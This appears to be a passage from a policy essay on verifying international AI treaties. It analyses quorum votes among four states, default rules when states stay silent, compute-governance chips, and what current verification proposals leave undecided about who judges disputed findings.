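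The rule could also depend on which state is silent. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an AI treaty could make refusal itself a violation. Such a rule would penalize A for withholding its own logs, but not for votes that B withholds.

Some proposals build a default into the chips. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down unless they receive regular confirmation that their owner is complying with the rules. If renewing A's permission to run needed signatures from three of the four states, any two could disable its data centre by not signing. If withdrawing permission needed three signatures, any two could keep the data centre running. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also describe a milder version in which a few of A's own chips grant the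 permissions, and the verifier can see the permissions but not refuse them.

A default also needs a deadline that everyone can rely on. Suppose the treaty applies the default on day 30. By then, B, C and D may hold three signed votes for a violation that haven't reached A because of a delay. A would apply the default of "no violation" while the others recorded a violation. Adding more states doesn't solve this problem, because it can happen even if everyone is honest.

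If envoys can always deliver documents within 30 days, votes could be due on day 30 and the default could apply on day 90. Between those dates, any state that held a quorum of votes would announce it by signed broadcast, which takes two 30-day rounds to tolerate one lying state. Every honest state would then know whether a quorum had formed. If a war or blockade could stop the envoys, the treaty should have no automatic default.

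### What current proposals leave open

Proposals for verifying AI treaties cover how to collect evidence in much more detail than who judges it. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in chips to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They examine verification protocols, not which organizations should carry them out. The verifier could be a government body or a third party. They think the accused state may more easily trust a third party to act in good faith, but that a third party may be less effective and take longer to set up.

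Their six layers would help any of the four designs by making violations harder to hide. But six layers that report to one verifier do not count as six participants, because a government that controls that verifier can misreport what all of them found. Their steps for ambiguous evidence are also written for a single unsure verifier, and do not settle a dispute between two verifiers that are sure of opposite findings.

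Scher and Thiergart focus on how two governments, such as the United States and China, could check each other. They discuss several tools that both sides would have to trust, and call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". In one example, country X writes a filter that country Y must run on the inputs and outputs of its AI models. The filter tells X only whether each item is permitted, and a multinational committee, cut off from outside networks, could examine the rest. The committee would face the counting problems above. Scher and Thiergart do not cover collective decision-making or enforcement.

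More recent work also leaves much of this open. Following a 2025 draft treaty, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) mentions a technical body staffed by representatives of certain signatory countries. The number of independent participants would depend on how many governments sent staff, and signatories without staff on the body would have to trust those with staff. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides verification and enforcement into preventing escape from controls, preventing uncontrolled acquisition of resources and detecting hidden capacity. It does not cover who would judge a disputed finding.

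*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers existing institutions as models. An agency like the IAEA would depend on its members' consent and could not enforce its findings alone. The paper also discusses the Financial Action Task Force, whose members agree to common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. Peer review of that kind would need a rule for what happens when reviewers disagree.

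*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that even a clearly defined condition for relaxing a treaty's limits may be hard to prove with evidence that every member trusts. Suppose a treaty has four members and a quorum of three. If the limits continue until a quorum votes to lift them, any two states that benefit from the limits can keep them in force by staying silent. If the limits instead expire unless a quorum renews them, any two states that want to be free of them can end them by staying silent.
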